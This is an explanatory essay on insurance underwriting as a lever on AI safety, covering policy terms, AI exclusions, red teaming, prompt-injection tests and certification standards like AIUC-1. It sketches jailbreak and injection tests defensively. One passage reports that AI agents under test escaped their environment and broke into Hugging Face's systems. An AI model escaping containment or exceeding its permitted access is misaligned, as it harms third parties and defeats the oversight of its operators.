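# Underwriting as a way to enforce AI safety practice

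## How insurance can change what an AI company does

Insurance is a contract in which one company takes on another's risk of loss for a fee, called the premium. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. Insurers underwrote ships, factories and cars long before artificial intelligence, and in some trades their terms shaped how people worked. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in the United States in 1896, and American state and local governments still write its model codes into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

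Companies that build or use AI now cause losses too. A judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had made up, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). That mistake cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Insurers that expect to pay for such losses have a reason to ask companies how they test their systems, and wanting cover gives companies a reason to answer. Whether this makes AI safer depends on what insurers ask for, and on whether the companies that train the most capable models need their cover.

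### One policy, from application to renewal

A hotel chain might want an AI agent to run its customer service by answering questions, changing bookings and paying refunds. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, with little or no human oversight. The chain is a deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its own business. It is also the policyholder because it buys the insurance.

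The chain will probably hire a broker, who acts for the buyer, describes the risk to several insurers and negotiates terms. The broker may approach an insurer (Americans often say "carrier") or a managing general agent (MGA), a specialist firm that underwrites and issues policies using an insurer's capital. Insurers often buy insurance of their own from a reinsurer, whose contract can exclude kinds of risk they would otherwise have accepted.

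The underwriter starts with an application form that asks the chain which model the agent runs on, what the agent can do without human approval and what has gone wrong before. The insurer Beazley already requires applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers also carry out or require performance evaluations, which test how often a system fails under the conditions of its use, and red teaming, which is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. If the insurer refuses cover, the applicant can lose customers too, because businesses routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove that they hold the relevant insurance.

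An underwriter who is willing to go ahead can still require a standard of practice. The insurer might require that a person approve every refund above $500, or that the chain pass an outside audit. AIUC, for example, ties its cover to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1. The insurer then quotes a premium, a limit (the most the policy will pay) and a retention (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays). With a limit of $5 million and a retention of $100,000, a loss of $1 million costs the chain $100,000 and the insurer $900,000. A discount for refund approvals gives the chain a reason to keep them, and the retention gives it a reason to avoid losses. Once both sides agree, the insurer binds the policy, which commits it to provide cover.

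During the policy year, the insurer can practise loss control, which means advising, inspecting and monitoring the company to try to prevent losses. For example, it might rerun its tests after the agent's supplier switches to a new model.

Suppose the agent then wrongly tells several thousand guests that they can cancel free of charge, and they demand refunds. The chain makes a claim, and the insurer's adjusters investigate. If the chain had switched off a safeguard that it promised to keep, the insurer may deny the claim. If the chain misstated a material fact on its application, the insurer may rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its start. If the insurer pays, it gains the right to pursue whoever caused the loss, perhaps the company that built the agent or the one that trained the underlying model. This right is called subrogation. At renewal, the underwriter reviews the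 file again, now with a year's experience, and can raise the price, add a condition or decline to renew.

### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that decisions like these amount to a private system of safety regulation, which can sometimes outperform the public one. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they first compare the information available to agencies, courts and insurers. Government agencies often inspect only a small sample of the conduct they regulate, and courts see only what the parties to a case put before them. Insurers cannot price a policy without knowing the risk, so they demand long applications, send engineers to inspect landfills and pool their claims data through rating bureaus.

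Insurers also have money at stake. Once the policyholder has paid its premium, the insurer keeps more of it when fewer covered losses occur, whereas a public inspector's pay does not depend on the number of accidents.

Competition then pushes insurers to use what they know. Suppose human approval of large refunds costs the hotel chain $20,000 a year and cuts the claims its insurer expects to pay by $50,000. An insurer that knows this can require the approvals and take $35,000 off the premium. The chain and the insurer each gain $15,000, and a rival insurer that ignores the precaution loses the customer. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums of this kind to a tax on harmful behaviour, since each company sees what its carelessness costs and decides which precautions are worth buying. They note that car insurers often gave a 20 per cent discount to owners who fitted Lojack, a transmitter that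 makes a stolen car easier to recover.

To reward a precaution with a lower premium, an insurer must know how much the precaution reduces expected claims. Workers' compensation insurers have many years of claims data, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that tying premiums to an employer's own record improved workplace safety, especially in larger firms. AI underwriters have much less data. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and reported that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that insurers could not always tell whether a policyholder used AI. An insurer that demands a costly precaution without being able to show the saving will lose business to a laxer one. Even in older lines of insurance, scholars dispute whether insurers make their policyholders safer, and the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel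 Schwarcz have documented cases in which they failed to do so.

### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

Many economists expect insurance to make people less careful. A company that will not pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, an effect known as moral hazard. Joseph Stiglitz wrote in 1983 that the more insurance people have against an event, and the better it is, the less incentive they have to avoid it. With insurance covering $900,000 of its $1 million loss, the hotel chain may decide that refund approvals are not worth the effort.

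In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says that insurance has a net regulatory effect when it reduces harm despite moral hazard, compared with what would have happened without it (usually, with legal liability acting alone). If insurers' efforts prevent harm *r* and moral hazard causes extra harm *m*, the net regulatory effect is *r* − *m* when that is positive. If *m* is larger, insurance has increased harm overall. Trout is the AIUC employee who led the later paper on agents, though AIUC did not fund this paper.

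Higher limits tend to increase *m*, because the policyholder bears less of each loss. How large *r* can become depends on how far the company's care fell short before it bought insurance. A company that can't pay for all the damage it could do, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has little reason to worry about the part it could never pay. Founders may also be overconfident, or may skimp on precautions while racing for customers. An insurer can correct little at a company that already understands its losses and bears them in full.

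Trout also distinguishes a company's level of care from its level of activity, just as a driver's caution differs from the number of miles they drive. Insurers can influence both, but care is harder for them to observe. The distinction matters because much of what insurers did about AI in 2026 affects how much companies use it far more than how carefully they use it.

### AI cover in late 2026

Most insured AI risk is covered by policies that never mention AI. Aon, a large insurance broker, puts the share at more than 90 per cent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, and AIUC has published a similar figure. The industry calls this silent cover: a general liability, cyber or professional liability policy neither includes nor excludes losses from AI, so the insurer and the customer find out whether a loss is covered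 only when someone makes a claim. Aon and AIUC both have something to sell to companies worried about AI risk, and PYMNTS notes that some in the industry call the warnings overblown. Claims have been few so far, as John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, acknowledged in remarks reported for Reuters by Saini in *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*.

Silent cover is a poor arrangement for safety on Trout's definition. It creates moral hazard to the extent that policyholders expect it to pay, but the underwriter has not asked about AI or charged for covering it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

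Insurers have begun to secure a way out. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, and its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's own description of three of them:

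| Form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation), from general liability cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from cover for products and completed work |

The insurer W. R. Berkley filed much broader wording, which bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions on file for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

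A filing permits an insurer to use an AI exclusion, but few policies seem to contain one yet. The Bloomberg Law article describes the rollout as limited. The insurer AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. The law firm Stewarts found in December, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), that cyber insurers had not widely adopted AI exclusions either. Marsh, the largest broker, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if the insurers impose these exclusions.

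A company whose policy excludes AI bears its own AI losses. This removes the moral hazard, but it also leaves no underwriter with a reason to ask about the company's testing. Some companies will respond by using less AI. CSIS describes this as regulation "by withdrawal", since the insurer sets no standard that a company could meet to regain cover.

The ways of exerting influence in the hotel chain's policy depend largely on affirmative AI cover, which is insurance that expressly covers losses from AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 offerings of this cover among the 26 insurance products and exclusions it examines. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, now with limits of up to $50 million. Most of the newer products come from MGAs. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised the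 limit to $25 million in January 2026, AIUC offers up to $50 million, and Testudo began underwriting in January 2026. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

Leung and colleagues counted the cover that insurers advertise, and they caution that a count based on contract wording would be substantially lower. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, which could rule out much of what buyers want to insure.

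### Frontier developers, application developers and deployers

The hotel chain would probably buy its agent from an application developer, a company that builds products on a frontier developer's model. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and sells ChatGPT.

Deployers have a strong reason to want insurance, because their suppliers' contracts leave them with most of the loss. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other model providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. An insurance limit of $25 million or $50 million may be enough to cover a hotel chain's likely losses. But the chain controls only which supplier it chooses, what its AI agent can access and who checks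 the agent's work.

An application developer controls the agent's instructions, tools and safeguards, and the tests it must pass before release. It also needs insurance to sell to corporate customers, who ask for proof of cover. A condition in one developer's insurance policy can therefore change a product that many deployers use.

Frontier developers control how their models are trained, and three of them account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers have the least to offer these companies. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay from its own balance sheet in its copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. A small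 policy still has some value to them because it shows regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. But it gives the insurer little leverage over a company that carries most of its exposure itself.

Claims may not reach the frontier developer's insurer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stewarts, the victim's ordinary cyber policy may well pay in such a case, but the operator's own cyber policy would not automatically cover an attack on somebody else. The loss would then fall first on the victim's insurer, which had never examined OpenAI.

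OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure its own risks. A captive can pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, whose underwriters then have a reason to examine it. Without a reinsurer, the developer would be judging its own safety practice and setting its own premium.

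## Examining an AI system before agreeing to cover it

An insurer has the most influence over an applicant before it agrees to cover them, while it can still refuse. In an inspection called due diligence, underwriters work out what they would be insuring and whether the applicant has described it accurately. For an AI system, a thorough underwriter has the applicant fill in a form, checks the records behind the answers, and then tests the system. Most underwriters seem to stop before the tests.

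### The form and the records behind it

The application form, which the London market calls a proposal form, begins with questions that any business insurer would ask, about revenue, sector and customers. For an AI agent, Trout and colleagues would add questions about whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much of its work a person checks, and whether it works alone or passes tasks to other agents. The underwriter also needs to know what the agent works with (text, code, voice or outside software) and how open-ended its job is. These answers help the underwriter judge how large a loss could grow before anybody noticed. If the hotel chain's agent only recommends refunds, an employee can catch a mistake before the chain pays any money.

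Trout and colleagues think questions about people may be among the most useful. The underwriter asks who is responsible for AI risk, what authority they have and whether they can explain the safeguards on the company's agents. A competent manager might mention the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three risky permissions: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An agent with all three could follow instructions in a malicious message to find confidential records and send them out.

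The underwriter then asks for records to check the company's answers on the form. Useful records include the results of tests before release, logs of incidents and near misses, the agent's access permissions, and evidence that the company can restore an earlier version. Override rates, which measure how often staff reject what the agent proposes, are especially useful. If the hotel chain's staff approve every refund the agent suggests, either the agent is very good or the staff aren't checking its suggestions.

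Insurers have relied too heavily on forms before. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber MGA, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that applicants for cyber cover used to tick "yes" to using multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at log-in. By his informal estimate, half of the time they had not deployed it properly. Insurers began to check only after a wave of ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021. AI underwriters may be just as trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

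### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare the scores of many models. Underwriters can often look up the scores, which makes benchmarks cheap to use. But a benchmark usually measures the underlying model, so two companies that build on the same model get the same score even if one has careful safeguards and the other has none. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for a first sorting of applicants but much less useful for pricing a particular deployment.

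A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails at its job. For the hotel chain's refund agent, a tester might write 1,000 simulated requests, in roughly the mix that real guests send, and count how many refunds the agent pays wrongly. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* sets strict conditions for such a test. The test should cover a single specified task. The developer should define which inputs the system will accept, for instance by restricting the topics. The insurer and developer should agree beforehand on what counts as a hallucination (a false output presented as fact). The test inputs should cover the whole range the system accepts or a representative sample of it. The insurer can then set an error threshold and pay when errors exceed it and cause a loss.

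If a system passes *n* independent, representative tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A refund agent that handles all 1,000 simulated requests correctly could still fail on up to about three in every thousand real ones, which would mean up to about 300 wrong refunds a year if it handles 100,000 requests.

Red teaming helps the underwriter judge how bad a failure could be. The tester might try to talk the agent out of its rules (jailbreaking) or hide instructions in a document it will read (prompt injection). Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may give in by the tenth message. They use the results to estimate the upper limit of a loss. But that estimate depends on the testers' skill and time, and a better-equipped attacker may do more damage.

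Munich Re also proposes using simulated attacks to estimate how often losses will happen. A tester would run many attacks that try to extract private data, and the share that succeed would feed into the estimate. The underwriter would still have to guess how many attacks the system will face. If one attack in a hundred succeeds, the expected number of breaches is ten a year for a system that faces a thousand attempts a year and almost none for a system that is rarely attacked.

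Fault injection, also called chaos testing, means breaking one part of a system on purpose and watching how the rest responds. Netflix, Amazon and Google made the practice common in ordinary software. Suppose the hotel chain uses one agent to look up bookings and another to pay refunds. The tester makes the first agent return the wrong guest's booking. The second may notice the mismatch and call a person, or it may pay the refund. The two agents together could lose money even if each works properly on its own, so testing them separately could miss the problem.

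### What the tester can see

The value of these tests depends on how much access the applicant gives the tester. If an agent refuses to make a payment, a tester who has only the public chat window cannot tell whether a payment limit stopped it or whether a differently worded request would have worked. A tester who can also see the agent's instructions, permissions and logs can find out. Trout and colleagues recommend charging meaningfully less to applicants who give more access, and they acknowledge that this access creates security risks and takes up the applicant's staff time.

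Cyber insurers partly solved this problem by scanning applicants' systems from outside for open network ports or signs of infection. Proeve doubts that AI insurers can do the same. An outsider can learn something about a public chatbot's resistance to prompt injection, but nothing about how much the chatbot is allowed to spend or when it must ask for approval.

Proeve also explains why neither side is eager for deeper access. Applicants worry that an insurer will use what it finds against them in a claim dispute. Insurers worry that if they discover a flaw and do nothing, the client could sue them for negligence. He says the lesson at the cyber MGA was that it was better not to know. An insurer in that position has a financial reason to ask for less evidence about safety, which weakens the case for insurers as private regulators.

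A deployer also cannot give an underwriter access that it does not have itself. The hotel chain can share its own agent's logs, but it knows little about how the frontier developer trained the model. *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a June 2026 report by Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, addresses this problem in the case of Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to vetted partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

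This claim is too strong for most policies. The UK's AI Security Institute did evaluate Mythos. Few companies can deploy a restricted model, and an underwriter can test a customer's agent without knowing how the developer trained the underlying model. The problem is much more serious for an insurer that wants to cover the frontier developer, or one whose customers might be attacked with a restricted model.

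### One model, two deployments

Suppose the hotel chain uses one model both to summarise suppliers' contracts for its lawyers and to run the refund agent, which pays guests up to $500 without approval. The two systems would have the same benchmark scores, but everything else an underwriter looks at would differ. Trout and colleagues make a similar comparison between an agent that summarises documents at a law firm and one that trades for a brokerage, both of which could hold the same certificate.

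| Examination | Contract summariser | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Only staff use it, and a lawyer acts on the result | Guests use it, and it pays money itself |
| Rule of two | Two permissions: it reads outside documents and private ones, but cannot send or change anything | All three: it reads guests' messages, sees private bookings and makes payments |
| Records | Evidence that lawyers check the original contract | Payment limits, incident logs and override rates |
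| Performance evaluation | How often it omits or invents a clause | How often it pays a refund that the chain does not owe |
| Red teaming | Whether hidden text in a contract can distort the summary | Whether a message can make it pay a stranger, and how many times |
| Fault injection | Little to learn, since no other system acts on its output | Whether it still pays when the booking system returns the wrong record |

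Suppose the refund agent passes all 1,000 simulated requests. Its 300 possible errors a year, at an average of $200 each, would cost $60,000. That is less than the chain's $100,000 retention, so the test suggests little risk to the insurer. Then the red team finds a message that repeatedly makes the agent refund $499 to any account. An attacker who sends it 5,000 times overnight would take nearly $2.5 million, and the insurer would pay about $2.4 million of that. The rule that a person must approve refunds above $500 would not stop the attack, because each refund is below that limit.

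The underwriter can now decline the application, offer a much lower limit, or bind cover for the summariser and exclude payments made by the refund agent. It can also bind the whole policy on condition that the chain caps unapproved refunds at $50,000 a day, which would keep one night's loss within the retention. Of these options, the cap would improve safety most, and the insurer would not have known to ask for it if it had looked only at the form and the average error rate. Underwriters may soon treat such agents as a separate class. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change how insurers underwrite and price.

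Restricting the cover also takes technical knowledge. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures in the frontier developer's model, because one such failure could hit many policyholders at once. But when the refund agent misstates a rule, the fault may lie with the model or with how the hotel chain set it up. They concede that it is often impossible to tell without good logs. An insurer that writes the exclusion without first checking the logs will have to argue about the cause when a claim arrives.

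### What insurers say they do

At a panel reported by The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re said underwriters can study lawsuits to see how often AI causes losses and how large they are, or they can "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Specialist insurers have used both approaches.

Munich Re has published the fullest description of its checks. According to slides by its lead AI underwriter for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), Munich Re first reviews how the developer built the model, from the business problem and the data through training to monitoring and updates. It then analyses the model's performance data. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same sequence and explains that the insurer uses the historical data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Munich Re told Computer Weekly that the method works on a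 "black box", a model whose inner workings nobody can inspect, but needs the customer's co-operation.

This kind of examination suits a model with one job and a clear right answer. If a fraud detector has screened millions of payments, its owner can count the frauds it missed. A chatbot that answers open-ended questions leaves no such record, so *Insuring Generative AI* is more tentative and describes how Munich Re would assess these systems. Munich Re now sells cover for them too. All of this comes from Munich Re itself, which does not say how many applicants it turns away.

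Armilla publishes less about its method. According to its website, its underwriters price from "a technical review of each system". Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters (2025) that the company had tested many of the hundreds of AI systems it had deployed, and that from the results it could tell how likely a system was to fail and what the failure could cost. Proeve puts the number of evaluations at more than 500.

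Armilla also counts outside audits and certificates as evidence, according to *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* by Dawson and Wahl (2026), both Armilla staff. None of these accounts explains what the review contains or what result would lead to a refusal, so for now they are closer to marketing than to documentation.

ElevenLabs, an AI voice company and AIUC customer, counts 51 requirements in the AIUC-1 standard. In its announcement of the policy, it says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. That is far more examination than a questionnaire provides. But we can't tell from the number of tests how often the agents failed, and ElevenLabs contributes to the standard that it passed. Proeve objects that an evaluator's results are not independent when it also sells the insurance.

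Testudo instead prices from records of American lawsuits. It does not need to connect to the applicant's AI systems, according to Insurance Edge's *Testudo Platform Monitors Global Litigation Risks* (2025). Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that it could quote within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the model's provider and what the business uses it for. A company can therefore improve its quote by choosing another supplier or use, but probably not by testing its agent more thoroughly. In Trout's terms, Testudo can influence the level of activity much more easily than the level of care.

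Lloyd's insurers have backed this method. Atrium, which manages a Lloyd's syndicate (a group of investors who underwrite together), announced that it and QBE had joined the panel behind Testudo's policy. Several QBE employees are also named as contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends performance evaluations and red teaming. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. An insurer can also reasonably try both methods while claims are scarce.

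Larger insurers mostly ask about governance. Chubb advises customers to document who is responsible for AI and to strengthen their checks on suppliers before renewal. Technology companies can buy ordinary professional liability cover with an AI clause from Vouch, Hartford or Hiscox. Proeve says these insurers price it on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, without assessing the AI.

There seems to be no public count of how many applicants are tested. Proeve judges that most AI underwriting relies on governance answers, and he calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Since most insured AI risk is still under silent cover, the tested share must be very small. Cost will keep it small for a while. Trout and colleagues admit that thorough examination takes so much manual work that many customers could not afford it, and they hope that automated tests and data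 from model providers will make it cheaper.

### Results that expire

A test result describes the system only as it was when tested. If the hotel chain changed one line of the refund agent's instructions the next morning, telling it to be more generous to guests who complain, the measured error rate would no longer apply. The frontier developer can also update the model without involving the chain. Munich Re cites research that found GPT-4's performance deteriorated over time, and notes that companies building on such models often cannot see when or how the models are updated.

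Munich Re addresses this by letting the cover change with the model. If it expects or detects a serious decline in the model's performance, it can pause the policy, adjust the performance threshold or charge more. A pause protects the insurer but leaves the customer uninsured just when failures become more likely, which gives the customer a strong reason to watch for updates and test them before adopting them.

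Certificates go out of date in the same way. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who writes about compliance certificates, advises buyers to ask an AIUC-1 holder for the results of its latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An underwriter who accepts a certificate in place of a fresh examination should do the same.

### Whether test scores predict claims

Gallagher Re's report argues that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", and it mainly criticises benchmarks. Leading models now score so close to the maximum on several popular benchmarks that the results barely distinguish them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions,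 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. A model that answers science questions well can still misread an instruction and cause a lawsuit.

Performance evaluations and red teaming avoid much of this because the tester writes them for one system, but two of Gallagher Re's complaints still apply. Users can send a deployed system a practically infinite variety of inputs, so no test covers them all. Testing applicants one by one also doesn't show an insurer whether they will fail together. Fifty hotel chains could each pass, and then one faulty update to the model they share could make all fifty pay wrong refunds in the same week. Better tests also cost money. Gallagher Re notes that running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost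 just under $5,000, before anyone had examined a customer's system.

The more basic difficulty is that, as far as Proeve has seen, nobody has publicly shown that test results predict claims. An underwriter would need evidence that a measurable signal, such as a hallucination rate, is associated with more frequent losses, and evidence of what those losses cost. He points out that a hallucination rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator and the version of the model. Claims are also scarce, and insurers that test will turn away the worst performers, so they will never learn what those companies would have cost them.

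Trout and colleagues defend testing by arguing that relying on past claims is no better. By the time an insurer has gathered years of claims, its customers will be using different models, whereas a test examines the system the insurer is about to cover. That is a good reason to test, but it does not show that the resulting numbers are accurate enough to set a price. Testing can still make a system safer. The hotel chain should fix the repeated $499 refund even if no one can estimate how often an attacker would have found it.

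Proeve would like an independent body to turn test results into evidence that underwriters can use to set prices, much as a credit rating agency assesses borrowers for lenders. But borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. An AI rater that depended on applicants for its fees would also have an incentive to rate them too favorably.

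## Standards and certificates as a condition of cover

An insurer that cannot afford to test every applicant can ask for a certificate instead. An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard, which is a list of requirements. The company pays for one audit and can show the result to any insurer or customer.

An insurer can enforce a standard by attaching consequences to it. Suppose the application developer that sold the hotel chain its refund agent wants liability cover. The insurer can refuse cover until the developer holds a certificate, and the developer pays an auditor to check that it meets the standard. The policy can also require the developer to keep the certificate current. If the certificate lapses, the insurer can raise the premium, stop covering the agent or decline to renew. Depending on the policy's wording, it may also be able to refuse a claim.

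An underwriter who asks one applicant for a daily cap on refunds changes one product. If a standard requires spending caps, every company that wants the certificate has to add them, including those that later buy cover elsewhere. Companies can also read the standard before they apply, so they know what to build.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that because large customers ask for proof of insurance, suppliers have to adopt the safeguards that insurers require. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout consulted for it. When it launched, the company announced that audit results would determine the cost and availability of its insurance (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI*, 2025). Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often enforce the steps a company must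 take to get certified.

For most of the market, requiring standards or certificates as a condition of cover is still a proposal. Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to consider which standards an applicant has been audited against. They also recommend that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat some standards as a sign of lower risk, and "possibly as a minimum requirement for insurability".

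### Four standards and one invented answer

Suppose the refund agent tells a guest that she can cancel a non-refundable booking for free. An underwriter might ask the developer about any of four standards, which differ in what they would have required the developer to do about invented answers.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets out how a company should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and review results. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it covers the management system, not the agent's behaviour. A developer whose agent sometimes invents answers, for example, would list this among its risks, choose a way to reduce it and keep records. It could decide that one wrong answer in fifty was acceptable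 and still be certified, as long as it had followed its own process.

ISO 42001 has the most developed supervision of the four. National accreditation bodies check the firms that issue certificates, and in July 2025 the standards bodies published separate requirements for those firms, listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Bureau Veritas, which sells these certificates, describes accreditation in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* as independent confirmation that a certifier has the expertise and processes for the job.

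The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for it. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI calls invented answers "confabulation" and suggests that developers verify the sources and citations in a system's output. An insurer can ask whether a developer follows this advice, but without a certificate it has to trust the developer's answer or check for itself.

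STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that already ran a similar scheme for cloud computing companies. At the basic level, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a catalogue from the software vendor 6clicks, describes this as a self-assessment. A higher level adds an outside audit. The Alliance's guidance is mostly about documents and procedures. Under that guidance, for example, companies that build AI applications should review their audit policies at least once a year. The developer would report which controls it has against invented answers, but would not have to report how often the agent invents one.

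AIUC-1 is the only one of the four written specifically for AI agents. Under its requirement on invented answers, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, developers of agents that produce text or speech must appoint outside experts to test for them at least every three months. The developer must keep a report that lists the kinds of error tested, the method and the findings, and tracks repairs against deadlines.

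Yet the requirement sets no maximum error rate for the agent. One developer's agent might invent a refund rule in one answer out of 200 and another's in one out of 20, and both developers could produce a complete report. AIUC may apply its own threshold when deciding whether to issue a certificate, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which developer it is dealing with.

| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
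|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | International standards bodies | US government agency | Industry association | A company that sells AI insurance |
| Who checks | Accredited certification firms | Nobody | The company itself, or an auditor at the higher level | AIUC tests; auditors it has approved review the evidence |
| How often it changes | Rarely; ISO reviews its standards about every five years | Rarely; NIST planned a formal review by 2028 | Occasionally; the controls have reached version 1.1 | Every quarter |
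| What the developer must show about invented answers | That it manages the risk by its own process | Nothing | Which controls it has | A quarterly test report, with no stated maximum error rate |

Quarterly updates to AIUC-1 let AIUC respond to new kinds of failure. According to *AIUC-1*, a page on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev, the update for the second quarter of 2026 focused on agents' permissions, suppliers, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. But two certificates issued six months apart may certify different things, so an insurer that makes AIUC-1 a condition of a twelve-month policy has to specify which version.

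Observers also disagree about how much of AIUC-1 depends on tests. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that every requirement needs a written policy, a technical safeguard, an operating process and quarterly red teaming by outsiders. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in two of the six areas, safety and society. If he is right, testing is thinnest in the areas that deal with harmful output and wider misuse, where a failure is most likely to hurt people outside the contract. He advises buyers to check whether a supplier also holds ISO 42001, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers the organisation behind it. Insurers could ask for both certificates.

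### Underwriters Laboratories

AIUC's founders often cite electricity as their precedent. When Chicago held its world's fair in 1893, electric lighting was new and fire insurers worried about the wiring. An electrician named William Merrill inspected it for them, and in 1894 he persuaded insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its engineers tested wires, fittings and fire doors, wrote standards for them and let manufacturers put a label on products that passed. UL inspectors then visited the factories to check that the goods matched the samples tested.

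The UL label gained force from the law. Insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, and the National Fire Protection Association later took it over. Cities and states adopted the code, which requires local officials to approve electrical equipment. A building inspector couldn't test a lamp on site, but he could look for a label from a laboratory he trusted. A manufacturer without one risked rejection by the inspector as well as the insurer. UL's history therefore shows that insurers can produce a standard worth adopting, but not that they could have enforced it alone. Trout and colleagues want governments to take a similar step for AI by recognising effective private standards in regulatory guidance or their own purchasing.

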